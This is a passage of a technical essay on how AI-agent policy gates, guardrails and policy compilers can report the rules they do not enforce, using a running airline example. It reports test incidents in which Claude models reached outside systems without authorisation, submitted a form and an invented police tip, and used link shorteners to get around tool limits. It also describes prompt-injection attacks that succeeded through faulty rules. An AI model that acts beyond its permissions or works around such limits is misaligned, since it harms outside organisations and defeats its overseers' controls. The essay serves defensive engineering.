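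The researchers found this only after they had finished the rest of their evaluation, which included nine designed attacks and 400 randomised scenarios in each military setting. They found each of the three omissions by a different accident. They corrected the system, repeated all their measurements and added a test that attempts to put a record in a forbidden location using every tool that can place one. The test passes only if the system refuses every attempt.

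They conclude that complete enforcement depends on the set of tools, and that a correct set of clauses does not guarantee it. A gap report organised by clause would have listed the location rule as enforced, although it was not enforced for three of the five tools. A report organised by effect, listing every tool that can produce the effect and the check that covers it, would probably have exposed the omission while someone was writing the report.

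The airline could develop the same problem. Its gate runs before booking changes and refunds. If the airline later gives the agent a tool for goodwill payments, the agent could pay a customer the full price of a non-refundable ticket without triggering the gate. This gap would open without any change to the gate's code, and the gate's report would still list C3 as enforced. The airline therefore needs to update the report whenever it adds a tool, even if the clauses stay the same.

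Kekatos and colleagues also found that their agent could supply some of the authorisations that were supposed to restrict it. The system now accepts these only from someone other than the agent. The airline's gate for C2 similarly relies on a manager, not the agent, having entered the approval it finds in the records.

### A network restriction that was not in force

Simulations and benchmarks can show that silent gaps exist, but not what harm they cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases with real consequences. During tests of their hacking ability, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during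 testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

The gap was the open connection, which made the access possible. Anthropic believed the connection was closed, so most of the harm probably happened because nothing reported that it was open. An automatic attempt to reach a public website before each test would have revealed the problem, and someone could have stopped the test.

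The unreported gap also delayed Anthropic's response. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and Anthropic did not identify the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. By then, the affected organisation had gone about seven months without a warning from Anthropic. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

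A later report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers less serious behaviour with what the company calls minimal real-world impact. In some cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it was not supposed to, and nothing stopped it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that one submission was an invented tip to the police.

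Other cases fit that description less well. Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages, so a restriction existed but did not cover every way of reaching a page. This resembles the incomplete coverage that Kekatos and colleagues found. Anthropic withheld many details to protect the organisations involved, so it is hard to tell whether its staff already knew about these gaps. If they did, a gap report would have changed little.

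Anthropic has responded with a classifier, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that detects when a model unexpectedly gains internet access or tries to escape a test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so it addresses both the gap and the failure to report it, provided that it recognises the attempt. Rijo reports that the company has also cut live web access in all its internal tests. That protects outside websites even when the classifier misses something, but Anthropic can no longer use those tests to observe how its models behave on the live web.

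## How can a mechanism state what it does not enforce?

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents, usually because old and new software had to work together. A newer program may send a requirement that an older program has no code to enforce. The older program can stop, or it can continue and report what it did not enforce. It can also check as much as possible and return the remaining checks in a form that another program can run.

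### Refusing what the recipient does not understand

Before a browser trusts a secure website, it reads the site's certificate, a signed file that ties a cryptographic key to a name. Certificates can carry extensions, which are extra fields that add information or limit what the key is for. Each extension has a "critical" flag, which the certificate's issuer can turn on. IETF's *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (2008), the Internet standard also known as RFC 5280, sets out what software must do with an extension:

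- If the software recognises the extension, it must process it, whether or not the flag is on.
- If the software does not recognise the extension and the flag is off, it may ignore the extension.
- If the flag is on and the software does not recognise the extension, or cannot process something in it, the software must reject the whole certificate.

One extension, "key usage", can limit a key to signing messages, so that nobody should accept its signature on another certificate. Software that ignores this extension would accept such signatures anyway. Issuers should therefore mark key usage as critical, which requires software to either apply the limit or reject the certificate.

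The issuer decides which gaps are acceptable without knowing what software will read the certificate. The software only has to understand the flag, so the rule works even for extensions newer than the software. But refusing a certificate also blocks legitimate use. The IETF warns issuers that critical extensions may stop a certificate from working in general use, and it requires them to leave the flag off for some extensions, such as the one that helps software find the issuer's key.

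It is less obvious what software should do when it understands only part of a critical extension. x500standard's *Lack of clarity in X.509* (2008), a mailing-list post about the underlying certificate format, describes a list of names in which the software can read some types but not others. It reports that browsers behaved differently in tests. RFC 5280, published a month earlier, requires software to reject Internet certificates in this case. A single unreadable name can therefore make a certificate unusable, and a rejection with no explanation does not identify the name that caused it.

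XACML, a language for access rules from the standards body OASIS, applies the same principle to actions. It divides the work between a decision point, which evaluates the policy, and an enforcement point, which controls access to the resource. In version 3.0, a request goes through these steps:

1. The enforcement point sends the request to the decision point.
2. The decision point evaluates the policy and returns a decision. It may attach obligations, which are actions the enforcement point must carry out, and advice, which the enforcement point may ignore.
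3. If the decision is "Permit", a standard enforcement point grants access only if it understands every obligation and "can and will discharge" them all.

The airline could use an obligation for C4, which its gate cannot enforce by refusing calls. The gate would act as the decision point and permit a booking change with the obligation "send a confirmation". The booking tool would act as the enforcement point and make the change only if it could send the confirmation. An older tool that didn't recognise the obligation would refuse every change, so the airline would quickly notice the problem.

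However, the information travels only one way. In a reply archived as OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Obligations* (2012), a contributor points out that the decision point cannot detect that the enforcement point could not comply. The airline's gate might record a thousand permitted changes while the booking tool blocked all of them.

Obligations can also make access depend on an unrelated system. In 2004, a participant on the OASIS mailing list imagined a doctor who cannot open an earlier X-ray because the policy requires an e-mail to the patient and the mail system is down. Another participant replied that network and power failures also block access. They do, but the obligation adds another possible failure. For C4, it would not be worth the added risk, because customers would rather change a flight and get the confirmation late than be unable to change it during a mail outage.

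XACML also lets operators choose an enforcement point that treats a failed obligation differently. A 2009 post on the OASIS list sets out the result for each type:

| Enforcement point | "Permit" with an obligation it cannot carry out | "Deny" with an obligation it cannot carry out |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Access denied | Access permitted |
| Deny-biased | Access denied | Access denied |
| Permit-biased | Access permitted | Access permitted |

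The base type has a surprising result in the last column. If the decision point denies a refund and attaches an obligation to log the attempt, the refund goes through when the log is unavailable. The standard's wording allows this reading because a base enforcement point denies access "only if" it can discharge the obligations, and the standard does not specify what should happen otherwise. The permit-biased type also conflicts with a general statement elsewhere in the standard that enforcement points must deny access unless they can discharge every obligation. An operator who wants refusal in every case should choose the deny-biased type. OASIS has since drafted version 4.0 of the standard.

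An XACML decision point can report more than the airline's gate, which returns only "allow" or "reject". Besides "Permit" and "Deny", it can return "NotApplicable" when it has no policy for the request and "Indeterminate" when it cannot evaluate one. If no rule covered a goodwill payment, the XACML decision point would return "NotApplicable", where the airline's gate would return "allow". The standard does not define how a base enforcement point responds to "NotApplicable", so the enforcement point still needs instructions for that case.

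### Enforcing what is possible and returning a status

Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a program restrict its own access to files, network connections and other resources. If an attacker later takes over the program, the restrictions remain. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, describes how a program uses it:

1. The program asks the kernel, the core of the operating system, which version of Landlock it supports.
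2. It lists the kinds of action it wants to block by default and removes any that this version cannot block.
3. It adds exceptions, such as permission to read files under one folder.
4. It applies the rules to itself and can't remove them afterwards.

The second step is necessary because the kernel returns an error if the list includes a kind of action it does not recognise. Landlock could not restrict TCP connections before version 4 or UDP traffic before version 10, so a program designed to restrict both will have to drop one or both from its list on many computers, and its user would not know that it had.

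Landlock's library for the Rust programming language handles the version check and keeps track of what it drops. When the program applies its rules, the library returns one of three values. A program could respond to them as follows:

| Value | Meaning | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| FullyEnforced | Every restriction the program requested is in force | Open untrusted files as planned |
| PartiallyEnforced | Some of the requested restrictions are in force | Warn the user, or turn off features that rely on a missing restriction |
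| NotEnforced | No ruleset is in force | Refuse untrusted files, or move the work to a virtual machine |

The library chooses a value by combining the results for each request. If one request is supported and another is not, the value is "partial", and no later success can change it back to "full". For example, a program on a version 1 kernel might ask to restrict both running files and moving them between folders. Landlock's tests check for a partial result here, because version 1 supports only the first restriction as an option.

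The program can also choose in advance among three Landlock settings for how the library treats unsupported requests. "BestEffort", the default, drops the unsupported restriction and keeps the others. "HardRequirement" returns an error. "SoftRequirement" abandons the whole ruleset without an error, which suits a program that would break under partial support. For example, version 1 kernels always block a sandboxed program from moving files between folders, so a developer whose program has to move files might prefer no sandbox on those kernels. A developer can combine settings, for example by requiring every version 1 restriction and treating newer ones as optional. These settings resemble the critical flag on a certificate, except that the program sets them for its own requests.

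The default is to continue because, Salaün argues, users run many different kernels and should get as much protection as theirs can provide. The library's documentation recommends checking for "FullyEnforced" during testing. For normal use, it recommends only checking that no error occurred and, optionally, logging incomplete enforcement or telling the user about it. Continuing makes sense for a photo viewer that would otherwise run with no sandbox, but a program that accepts dangerous files because it expects the sandbox to contain them should use "HardRequirement".

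A developer who checks only for errors can miss that Landlock has left some of a program's threads (the parts that run at the same time) unrestricted. By default, Landlock restricts only the thread that requests it. Version 8 added an option to restrict every thread, but on older kernels the best-effort setting drops this option. The call still succeeds, so the developer can detect the gap only by checking the returned status record, where the field "all_threads" is false.

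The status does not list the missing restrictions, but it includes the Landlock version in use, so a developer who sees version 3 can look up that TCP restrictions are missing. A more serious limit is that "FullyEnforced" covers only what the program requested. Salaün lists several actions that Landlock cannot yet restrict, including changes to a file's owner or permissions. A policy's ban on those changes would go unenforced even when the status was "FullyEnforced". The airline's gate could make the same mistake by returning "fully enforced" when it was asked to enforce only C1, C2 and C3, and not C4, C5 or C6.

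A status can also travel with the data it describes. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which Internet addresses they can reach. Their announcements carry attributes, and a router that does not recognise an "optional transitive" attribute should still pass it on. If it does, it sets a flag called the Partial bit. A later router that recognises the attribute must leave the flag on, because an earlier router did not recognise it. A reply on Cisco Community quotes these rules from an older version of the standard, and the current version, RFC 4271, retains them. BIRD's *BGP repropagation practices on not well known attributes* confirms that BIRD, an open-source router program, sets the flag on attributes it does not recognise.

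According to an IETF draft on BGP attributes, a router that does not recognise an optional, non-transitive attribute must "quietly" ignore it and not pass it on. Later routers then have no sign that the attribute existed. The designers of each attribute therefore decide whether later routers receive any sign that an earlier one did not recognise it.

The Partial bit shows that some router did not recognise the attribute, but not which router. A router can't check an attribute it doesn't recognise, so a malformed one may cross several networks before any router detects the error. Under the original rules, the router that detected it had to reset its connection to the neighbour that sent the attribute, even if that neighbour had only passed it on. The reset also disrupted valid routes. *Optional Transitive Error Handling* (Scudder and Chen, 2010) proposed a second flag to show whether the direct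 neighbour had recognised the attribute. *Revised Error Handling for BGP UPDATE Messages* (Chen, 2015) later addressed the wider problem of resets. The withdrawn Kubernetes status field would have held more detail than a single bit, with a reason for each gap.

### Returning the undecided part as a smaller policy

A check may have the right rule but lack a fact it needs. XACML lets a decision point list the missing facts, although the list may be incomplete and supplying them may not be enough to get access. Partial evaluation is more useful because it returns the part of the rule that still needs checking. To use it in Open Policy Agent, the policy engine on which Gatekeeper is built, the caller marks some facts as unknown. The engine then produces a new policy to evaluate once those facts are available, instead of a decision such as "allow" or "deny".

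C2 is short enough to work through by hand. Let a be the amount of a refund in dollars, and let m be true if a manager has approved it. The rule is:

allow = (a ≤ 500) or m

Suppose the agent requests a $700 refund and nobody has asked a manager yet. Substituting the known amount gives:

allow = (700 ≤ 500) or m
allow = false or m
allow = m

The remaining policy is "allow if a manager has approved". The gate can send this to whatever system handles approvals, and that system doesn't need the $500 limit to evaluate it. For a $300 refund, the first part of the original policy is true, so the result is "allow" and the airline doesn't have to involve a manager.

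Adding C1 and C3 makes the method more useful. Let i be true if the agent has identified the customer, and let n be true if the fare is non-refundable:

allow = i and ((a ≤ 500) or m) and not n

For an identified customer with a refundable fare and a $700 refund, the expression again reduces to m. If the fare is non-refundable, the expression is false whatever the manager decides, so the gate can refuse immediately without asking the manager.

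Cedar, a policy language developed at Amazon, returns the same information in a more structured form. Its policies either permit or forbid something. Cedar denies a request unless some permit policy applies, and any forbid policy that applies overrides every permit. The airline could write these three policies:

- P1 permits a refund if the agent has identified the customer.
- F1 forbids a refund above $500 unless a manager has approved it.
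- F2 forbids a refund on a non-refundable fare.

In a partial response, Cedar sorts permit and forbid policies into those that hold, those that do not, and those still undecided. For the $700 refund on a refundable fare, P1 holds, F2 does not, and F1 remains as "forbid unless a manager has approved". The response gives no overall decision because F1 could still block the refund. If F2 had held, the decision would already be "deny". Once the manager's answer is available, Cedar can evaluate the remaining policies with the same procedure it uses for complete policies, as its formal model describes.

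The remaining policy is valid only for the facts used to produce it. If the agent raised the refund from $700 to $5,000 while the manager was deciding, the remaining policy would still be "allow if a manager has approved", which doesn't mention the amount. The manager's approval of the $700 refund would then also allow the $5,000 one. Cedar keeps the original request and data in the response, so the airline can compare them with the refund it is about to issue.

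Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error. If the approval field were missing, F1 could fail and be ignored, and P1 would then allow the refund. It would be safer to put the approval condition in the permit policy, because ignoring a permit leaves the default of "deny". Partial evaluation can reveal some of these problems in advance, since Cedar marks a remainder that will always cause an error. It also requires a schema, which defines the data that policies can use, and Cedar checks the policies against it first. The programming interface is still marked as experimental in Cedar's source code.

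Open Policy Agent presents partial evaluation mainly as a way to save time, because a server can do the slow part of a check once and reuse the result. Its *REST API Reference* lists an interface that lets other programs request partial evaluation. *Beyond Denial* (2026) applies Cedar's version to OpenClaw, an AI agent that would otherwise encounter a rule only when a call failed. The agent can query in advance what must be true for a type of action to be allowed, and Cedar still checks each action separately. At the airline, an agent that queried the refund rules before discussing refunds would find that larger ones need a manager, so it could avoid promising a customer $700 on the spot.

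Policy engineers also use "residual" for what partial evaluation returns, but they mean only the rules left undecided for one request, not everything in the policy that goes unenforced. Because nobody wrote C4, C5 and C6 in the policy language, partial evaluation may return no residual once C2 is settled, even though those three remain unenforced.

The airline could bring the two meanings closer by encoding those clauses with facts the gate never receives. For C6, it could add a rule that a message may go out only if "misleading" is false, and always mark that fact as unknown. The gate would then report C6 as undecided for every message, and a person or another check could resolve it. The gate would be no better at judging messages, but it would not return "allow" while C6 was undecided.

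### Passing on an unfinished proof

Software verification has a similar problem. A model checker tries to prove that a program meets a specification in every state the program can reach. It may find a proof or a violation, or it may run out of time or memory first. Traditionally, when it ran out, the user learned almost nothing from the hours of work the checker had already done.

*Conditional Model Checking* (Beyer, 2011) proposed that a model checker should always return a condition, Ψ. The program meets its specification as long as it stays in states where Ψ is true. If the proof is complete, Ψ is "true". If the tool runs out of time, Ψ describes the part it verified, and the next tool can concentrate on the rest.

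Suppose a tool tries to prove that the airline's refund code never pays back more than the customer paid. It finishes the proof for bookings of up to nine passengers and then runs out of memory. Its condition would be:

Ψ: passengers ≤ 9

Another verifier would need to check only larger bookings. If no verifier could finish the proof, the airline could use Ψ as a run-time rule and have a person handle refunds for larger groups. The existing proof would then cover every refund the program was allowed to issue automatically.

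SoSy-Lab (2018), Beyer's research group, gives an example of three verifiers run in sequence, each passing its condition to the next. The first explores runs up to a limited length, the second tracks the exact values of variables, and the third tracks logical relations between them. The group tested sequential combinations on 85 C programs based on hard cases from a 2012 verification competition, with limits of 15 minutes and 15 gigabytes of memory. Beyer reports that repeated runs with different conditions significantly improved the results, the share of states covered, and the speed. Contract quotients, covered in a later section, use a related approach to work out what a missing component must do.

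A proof can also appear complete when it rests on an assumption that nobody has checked. Many static checkers, which look for errors without running the program, skip some properties and assume that certain problems never occur, because checking everything would be too slow or produce too many false alarms. *Collaborative Verification and Testing with Explicit Assumptions* (Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, 2012) describes how to make each of these compromises explicit, so that another checker or a test generator can compensate for it.

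Arithmetic overflow is a typical example. A common format for whole numbers in programs cannot hold values above 2,147,483,647, and adding past that limit can produce a negative result. If the airline stored prices in hundredths of an Indonesian rupiah, the limit would be about 21.5 million rupiah, which a family's tickets could exceed. A checker that assumes overflow never happens might prove that every refund total is positive. If that assumption is written down, a test generator could try large family bookings and find the error. Otherwise, a tester might reasonably skip the property because the checker has apparently proved it.

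In experiments by Christakis and colleagues, their method found more errors and proved more properties than static checking or testing alone. It also outperformed combinations of the two that did not document the checker's compromises, so the benefit cannot come just from adding another check. However, the experiments concerned ordinary programs, and a test generator can act on an assumption written in code much more easily than a manager can act on a warning about misleading messages.

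Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz later used this information to steer test generation towards the runs a checker has left unverified (*Guiding Dynamic Symbolic Execution toward Unverified Program Executions*). A tester with limited time can then spend less of it repeating what the checker has already proved.

### Choosing between the designs

The designs differ most in what happens when the recipient ignores the report.

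| Design | Cost | Older systems | Precision | If the recipient ignores the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical extension | One flag, plus rejected certificates | Reject certificates with new critical extensions | Identifies the requirement, but a bare rejection gives no reason | The software breaks the standard and may misuse the key |
| XACML obligation | Both sides must agree on what each obligation means | Deny access, unless permit-biased | Names each required action | Access goes ahead without the action, and the decision point is not told |
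| Landlock status | A version check and one returned record | Keep working with fewer restrictions | Three values, plus the version in use | The program runs with a gap |
| BGP Partial bit | One flag | Pass the attribute on | Shows that a gap may exist, but not where | The network uses the route as usual |
| Partial evaluation | Someone must write the policy in a suitable language | Cannot use the remainder unless they can run that language | Gives the exact undecided rule for one request | No approval exists yet, so the action waits unless the caller treats "undecided" as "allow" |
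| Verification conditions and assumptions | Tools must share a format | Cannot use the information without changes | Describes the unverified states or the assumption | People may trust a proof beyond what it covers |

Landlock and BGP work well with old systems because neither stops when it finds a gap, but this also makes their reports easy to ignore. Critical extensions and obligations are harder to ignore but can turn a minor incompatibility into an outage. Partial evaluation avoids some of this tradeoff because it can decide the requests it has enough facts for and hold only the others. It works only for clauses that someone can write as precise rules, which excludes much of what AI operators worry about.

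The airline can use different designs for C2, C4 and C5. Partial evaluation suits C2, because a refund can wait for a manager and is hard to recover once paid. For C4, the booking tool could queue a confirmation and return a status if the mail system is down, so that customers can still change their flights. For C5, the classifier could return "language not covered" with each Portuguese message, and the software that sends messages could hold those for staff.

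C6 is harder to handle this way. If the gate returned it as undecided for every message, someone would have to read each one before the customer did, and the airline would lose most of the benefit of having an agent. It would be more practical to hold only messages about refunds and compensation, where a misleading statement about customers' rights is most likely to cost them money, and to record the rest of C6 as a standing gap.

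## What do AI guardrails and policy compilers report about the rules they drop?

Partial evaluation and most of the other designs above need a policy already written in a precise form, but most operators of AI agents have a document in ordinary English instead. Policy compilers turn such a document into rules a gate can apply, usually with a language model. The translation drops some clauses, and an operator who receives ten working rules can't tell from the rules alone what else the document required.

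### From a policy document to a gate

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that works in four steps:

1. Parse: ordinary code splits the document into clauses and records the section each one came from.
2. Extract: a language model turns each clause into candidate rules of the form "block these tools when this condition holds". It has to pick the condition from a fixed list that a person has prepared. The model does this five times.
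3. Resolve: code compares each candidate with the available tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects candidates that could not work. It then merges duplicates and drops candidates that too few of the five runs produced.
4. Materialize: the compiler writes out the surviving rules, each with its source sentence, and a compilation report that records every rejection and repair.

The third step matters because a gate applies a bad rule exactly as written. The retail policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that do the authenticating, so the agent could never have used any tool. The compiler removed those two tools from the rule. Its report lists the condition, the removed tools, the original sentence and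 the reason: "tool satisfies the condition it would be blocked by".

The airline policy produced 79 candidate rules, of which ten were kept. Of the 69 that were dropped, 42 were duplicates and the compiler rejected 27. In retail, 53 candidates became five rules, with three rejections. When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks on a separate set of candidates, eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not function.

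A rejection in the compilation report may not be a gap, because another candidate rule from the same clause may have survived, or the rejected rule may have made no sense, like one that required authentication in a domain with no authentication tool. To find the gaps, an operator would have to group the entries by clause and look for clauses with no surviving rule.

Even then, the list of rejections might omit some clauses. C3 fits the compiler's format easily, as a rule that blocks the refund tool when the fare is non-refundable. C4 requires the agent to send something, which is hard to express as a reason to block a tool. If the model never proposed a rule for C4, the compiler would have nothing to reject, and the list would not mention the clause.

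### Violations that nobody counts

Yu and colleagues tested the compiled gates with an agent built on Gemma, a small open-weight model. To count violations, they wrote separate reference rules by hand, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail, and applied them to the recorded conversations, because using the same rules the gate enforces would have been circular. The table gives the share of state-changing tool calls that broke a reference rule.

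| Domain | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

The airline agent made only a third as many changes with the gate, which refused 226 attempts. The gate helps a lot on either reading of the rule about customer confirmation, but the size of the improvement also depends on the reading. If a single "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the airline rate without the gate is 36.8%, and the retail rates are 13.6% and 5.3%.

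But these rates measure compliance with the reference rules, not with the policy. With R for the policy's clauses and E for the enforced ones, as before, let M be the clauses that the reference rules measure. Then:

gaps that show up in the violation rate = M \ E
gaps that do not = R \ (E ∪ M)

Suppose the airline compiled rules for C1, C2 and C3 and wrote reference rules for C1 to C4. Its violation rate would include forgotten confirmations, which break C4, but not leaks of customer data or misleading statements, because neither set has rules for C5 or C6. The airline could lower the rate by deleting the reference rule for C4.

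The choice of M can greatly affect the measured violation rate. In retail, the reference set originally had nine rules, and the violation rate with the gate was 3.3%. To audit the set, Yu and colleagues asked another language model for a second opinion on 160 calls across both domains and checked the disagreements against the records. The reference rules had missed a refund to the wrong payment method and two exchanges of an item for itself. Yu and colleagues added two rules for the policy clauses these calls broke, and the rate rose to 6.9%, although neither the gate nor the agent's behaviour had changed. The two clauses account for 21 of the 40 retail violations in the table.

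Other clauses are probably missing from both the compiled rules and the reference rules, which leaves them, in Yu and colleagues' words, "neither enforced nor measured". The compiler produced candidates from only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve sections of the retail policy, though some of the other sections may contain nothing a gate could check. When the auditing model had the full policy, it also flagged 14 calls under clauses that the reference rules did not cover, such as the limits on which cancellation reasons the insurance accepts. That model made many factual mistakes elsewhere in the audit, so the 14 calls would need to be checked before being counted as violations.

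A similar clause appears in another evaluation on the same benchmark. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which checks an agent's actions against rules written in Datalog, a logic language. The airline and retail policies both tell the agent to make one tool call at a time. The benchmark does not explicitly score this requirement and FORGE's rules did not enforce it, but the researchers counted violations anyway. In the airline domain, the share of tool-calling turns that contained more than one call was 34.5% without FORGE and 34.0% with it. In retail, the figures were 20.6% and 20.4%.

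Task scores alone would not have shown this. Counting the calls in each turn is also very easy, so an operator who can't enforce a clause may still be able to add it to M.

### What a compiler cannot test and what it never finds

Some tools record the requirements they cannot turn into a check. The pipeline in *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from laws and corporate standards. A language model then labels each rule as testable or not, with a short reason and possible sources of evidence, such as logs, configuration files or the system's inputs and outputs.

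The model marked 85.7% of the distinct rules from the HIPAA Privacy Rule, a US regulation on health data, as testable, but only 33.3% of those from Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act. The other two thirds make a useful gap report, because a compliance officer could read through them and decide who should handle each rule.

The pipeline can label a rule "not testable" and give a reason only if it has extracted that rule, so any rule it misses goes unreported. Datla and colleagues had people mark the passages in each document that contain rules. The pipeline found 76% of these passages in their HIPAA sample but only 55% in their AI Act sample.

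For an operator, missed passages are a worse problem than rules marked untestable, because those rules are at least recorded. The fix is to number every passage in the document and require each one to have a rule, a reason for having none, or a note that it contains no requirement.

Palumbo and colleagues do something similar with a translation pipeline that first breaks the policy into numbered requirements, each with a single condition. Every generated rule has to cite the requirement it came from. The pipeline's checks fail if a requirement has no rule, or if a rule has no requirement to justify it. If the airline used this pipeline and no rule cited C4, the checks would reveal the omission. They would not catch a clause lost in the initial numbering, so someone should compare the numbered list with the original document.

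### Rules that enforce less than their clause

A policy clause can have a rule and still be only partly enforced. The airline policy in τ²-bench requires the customer's explicit confirmation before any change. The gate from NOMOS uses up a confirmation each time the agent attempts a change, so a second change needs a second confirmation. FORGE's handwritten airline rule accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the customer's earlier messages and does not tie it to a particular booking, so a customer who agreed to cancel one booking could satisfy the rule for another. A list of covered clauses would not show this difference between the two systems.

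Yu and colleagues found a case where this kind of weakness let an attack through. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, and wrote a policy for each of its domains because it has no written policy. The travel policy allows the agent to create a calendar event only if the user requested its title and participants, but the compiled rule checked only whether the user had asked for some kind of change. Because one user had asked the agent to send an email, the rule let the agent follow a planted instruction and add a hotel booking to the user's calendar.

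Other rules could never block anything. One was meant to prohibit sending to unknown recipients by checking an argument called "recipient". Several of the tools it guarded had no such argument (the e-mail tool called it "recipients"), so the rule allowed every call to them. In the benchmark's Slack domain, which simulates a workplace chat system, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded, all through a rule with this fault. An operator reading the rule file would have seen a rule against unknown recipients and reasonably assumed that it worked.

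Yu and colleagues added a simple comparison of argument names to the compiler, which finds this fault. With the rule repaired, none of the Slack attacks succeeded. But the agent's success rate on ordinary Slack tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%, because these tasks often involve a channel or link that the agent finds in a message and the user never names. Someone deciding whether to keep the clause would need to know that the higher success rate had partly depended on the rule not working.

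FORGE's pipeline uses back-translation to detect rules that work but mean the wrong thing, which comparing argument names can't do. A language model receives a rule without its source text and describes in English what the rule does. The pipeline then compares this description with the original requirement. Without the source text, the model is less likely to read the intended meaning into an ambiguous rule.

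Back-translation and the pipeline's other checks still let errors through. Palumbo and colleagues generated five translations of the airline policy and ran each one 15 times on held-out tasks. Two translations and the handwritten policy succeeded in every run, while the worst translation succeeded in ten. In most of the failures, the translated rules blocked a legitimate cancellation. In the original policy, the customer's reason for cancelling matters only if the claim rests on travel insurance, but some translations required an acceptable reason for every cancellation.

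During development, all five translations agreed with a language-model judge on every recorded decision. The recordings contained three attempted cancellations, and the judge labelled all three as violations, so a rule that banned every cancellation would also have passed.

### Conditions the enforcement software cannot check

Sometimes the compiler interprets a clause correctly, but the enforcement software does not support part of it. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) describes this problem with the Policy Machine, access-control software from the US standards agency NIST. The paper's system uses a language model to record who may do what, on which resource and under what condition. Ordinary code then converts the result into a policy that the Policy Machine can load.

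The Policy Machine cannot check the conditions. Suppose a university's policy lets students register for a course until registration closes. The system can export this permission in two ways:

- The standard export lets students register at any time and writes the condition into the file as a comment.
- The strict export leaves the permission out, so the Policy Machine refuses all registrations. It lists the permission separately, with its condition and source sentence, so that the university's own application can check the date.

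Under the standard export, 98 of the 715 permissions (13.7%) were broader than the source text. A person who opens the file can see this in the comments, but the Policy Machine ignores them. The strict export denied 23 of 390 test requests that the standard export had granted. Habib and colleagues recommend the strict export for real use.

That seems right, provided that someone builds the missing check. Otherwise students can't register at all, though their complaints would soon reveal the problem.

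Duties cause a related problem because the export turns both "must" and "may" into permissions. A clerk who must send a letter becomes a clerk who is allowed to send one. The intermediate file keeps the original wording, and an audit could use it to check whether the letters were sent. The airline's C4 would need the same kind of audit.

Habib and colleagues also use back-translation, but their judge compares the rewritten rule directly with the source sentence. The judge and a few simple checks flagged 10.5% of the 714 sentences for human review, including 26 of the 31 that the system had got wrong. A reviewer would read about 75 sentences and miss five errors, so an operator with a short policy might prefer to read all of it.

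### Rules that become advice

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes a system that compiles written rules for in-car voice assistants into executable instructions. One rule says that when the air conditioning goes on, the assistant must close any window that is more than 20% open. The compiler turns this into an instruction to read the window positions and require a "close" command for each window above the limit. If the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's is fully open, and the model proposes only to switch on the air conditioning, the system sends the draft back with the two missing commands written out.

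This helps more with clauses like C4 than a gate that can only refuse, because the model is told exactly which action is missing, though it still has to add that action. If a draft still has problems after the last round of checks, the published algorithm revises it once more and releases it without another check.

If the compiler cannot confirm that a required command has valid arguments, it drops the command and downgrades the rule to advice. A second language model then decides whether any advisory finding is worth passing on. In a car, it is reasonable not to force a command that may be malformed, but the published design has no step that tells the manufacturer that the rule now depends on a model noticing it rather than on a code check. A check that crashes also produces no finding, so the system treats the draft as if it had passed that check.

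On 30 test tasks with three attempts each, the system succeeded at least once on 80.0% of tasks, compared with 66.7% for the organisers' baseline. It succeeded all three times on 53.3%, compared with 50.0%. Bouchekir and colleagues say the results are inconsistent partly because the checks "are silent when no compiled rule covers the task", and they want to make more of the policy executable. Since the compiler itself downgrades the rules, it could list them with almost no extra work. The manufacturer would then know which ones to work on first.

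### Guardrails on what the agent writes

All of this leaves out most of what an agent writes to people. Yu and colleagues state that their gate does not cover policies about what an agent may say. When Palumbo and colleagues tested their best-performing policy on AgentDojo with a prompt that repeats the user's request, ten attacks still had an effect in 4,745 runs. In all ten, the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its reply, which involves no tool call. The airline's C6 has the same problem, and so does C5 whenever the agent types the data into a message.

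A guardrail can check text, but its answer may not show how uncertain it is. Palumbo and colleagues describe a personal assistant that shares its owner's availability with a manager. The assistant's first draft mentioned doctor's appointments and stress about a failed client pitch. One of FORGE's rules uses a language model to check whether the draft gives reasons for the owner's absence. The check found that it did, so FORGE blocked the draft, and the second version gave only days and times.

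That is a good result, but Datalog rules use only true and false, with no built-in way to express doubt, so a message that barely passes gets the same "allow" as one that is plainly harmless. Palumbo and colleagues also say that nobody has established how often the language model would miss a disclosure when someone is trying to evade it. For C5, the airline should want both a classifier's score for each message and its miss rate on realistic tests.

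Another problem with commercial guardrails is that they do not always run. When its filter has not run, Azure OpenAI returns an error object that software can act on directly. Using Microsoft's list of tested languages takes more work, because a developer has to read the documentation, add a language detector and decide how to handle messages in other languages.

A single signal for a whole request is also too coarse when a guardrail checks only part of it. Suppose the airline's agent sends a short message with a PDF itinerary attached, and the classifier scores the message but can't open the PDF. It could then report "no personal data found" even if the itinerary contains some. The classifier should return a result for each part, such as "message checked, attachment not checked". For a long document, it could return the number of characters it checked and the total, so that the software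 that sends messages could hold any document that wasn't fully checked.

### Actions that no rule covers

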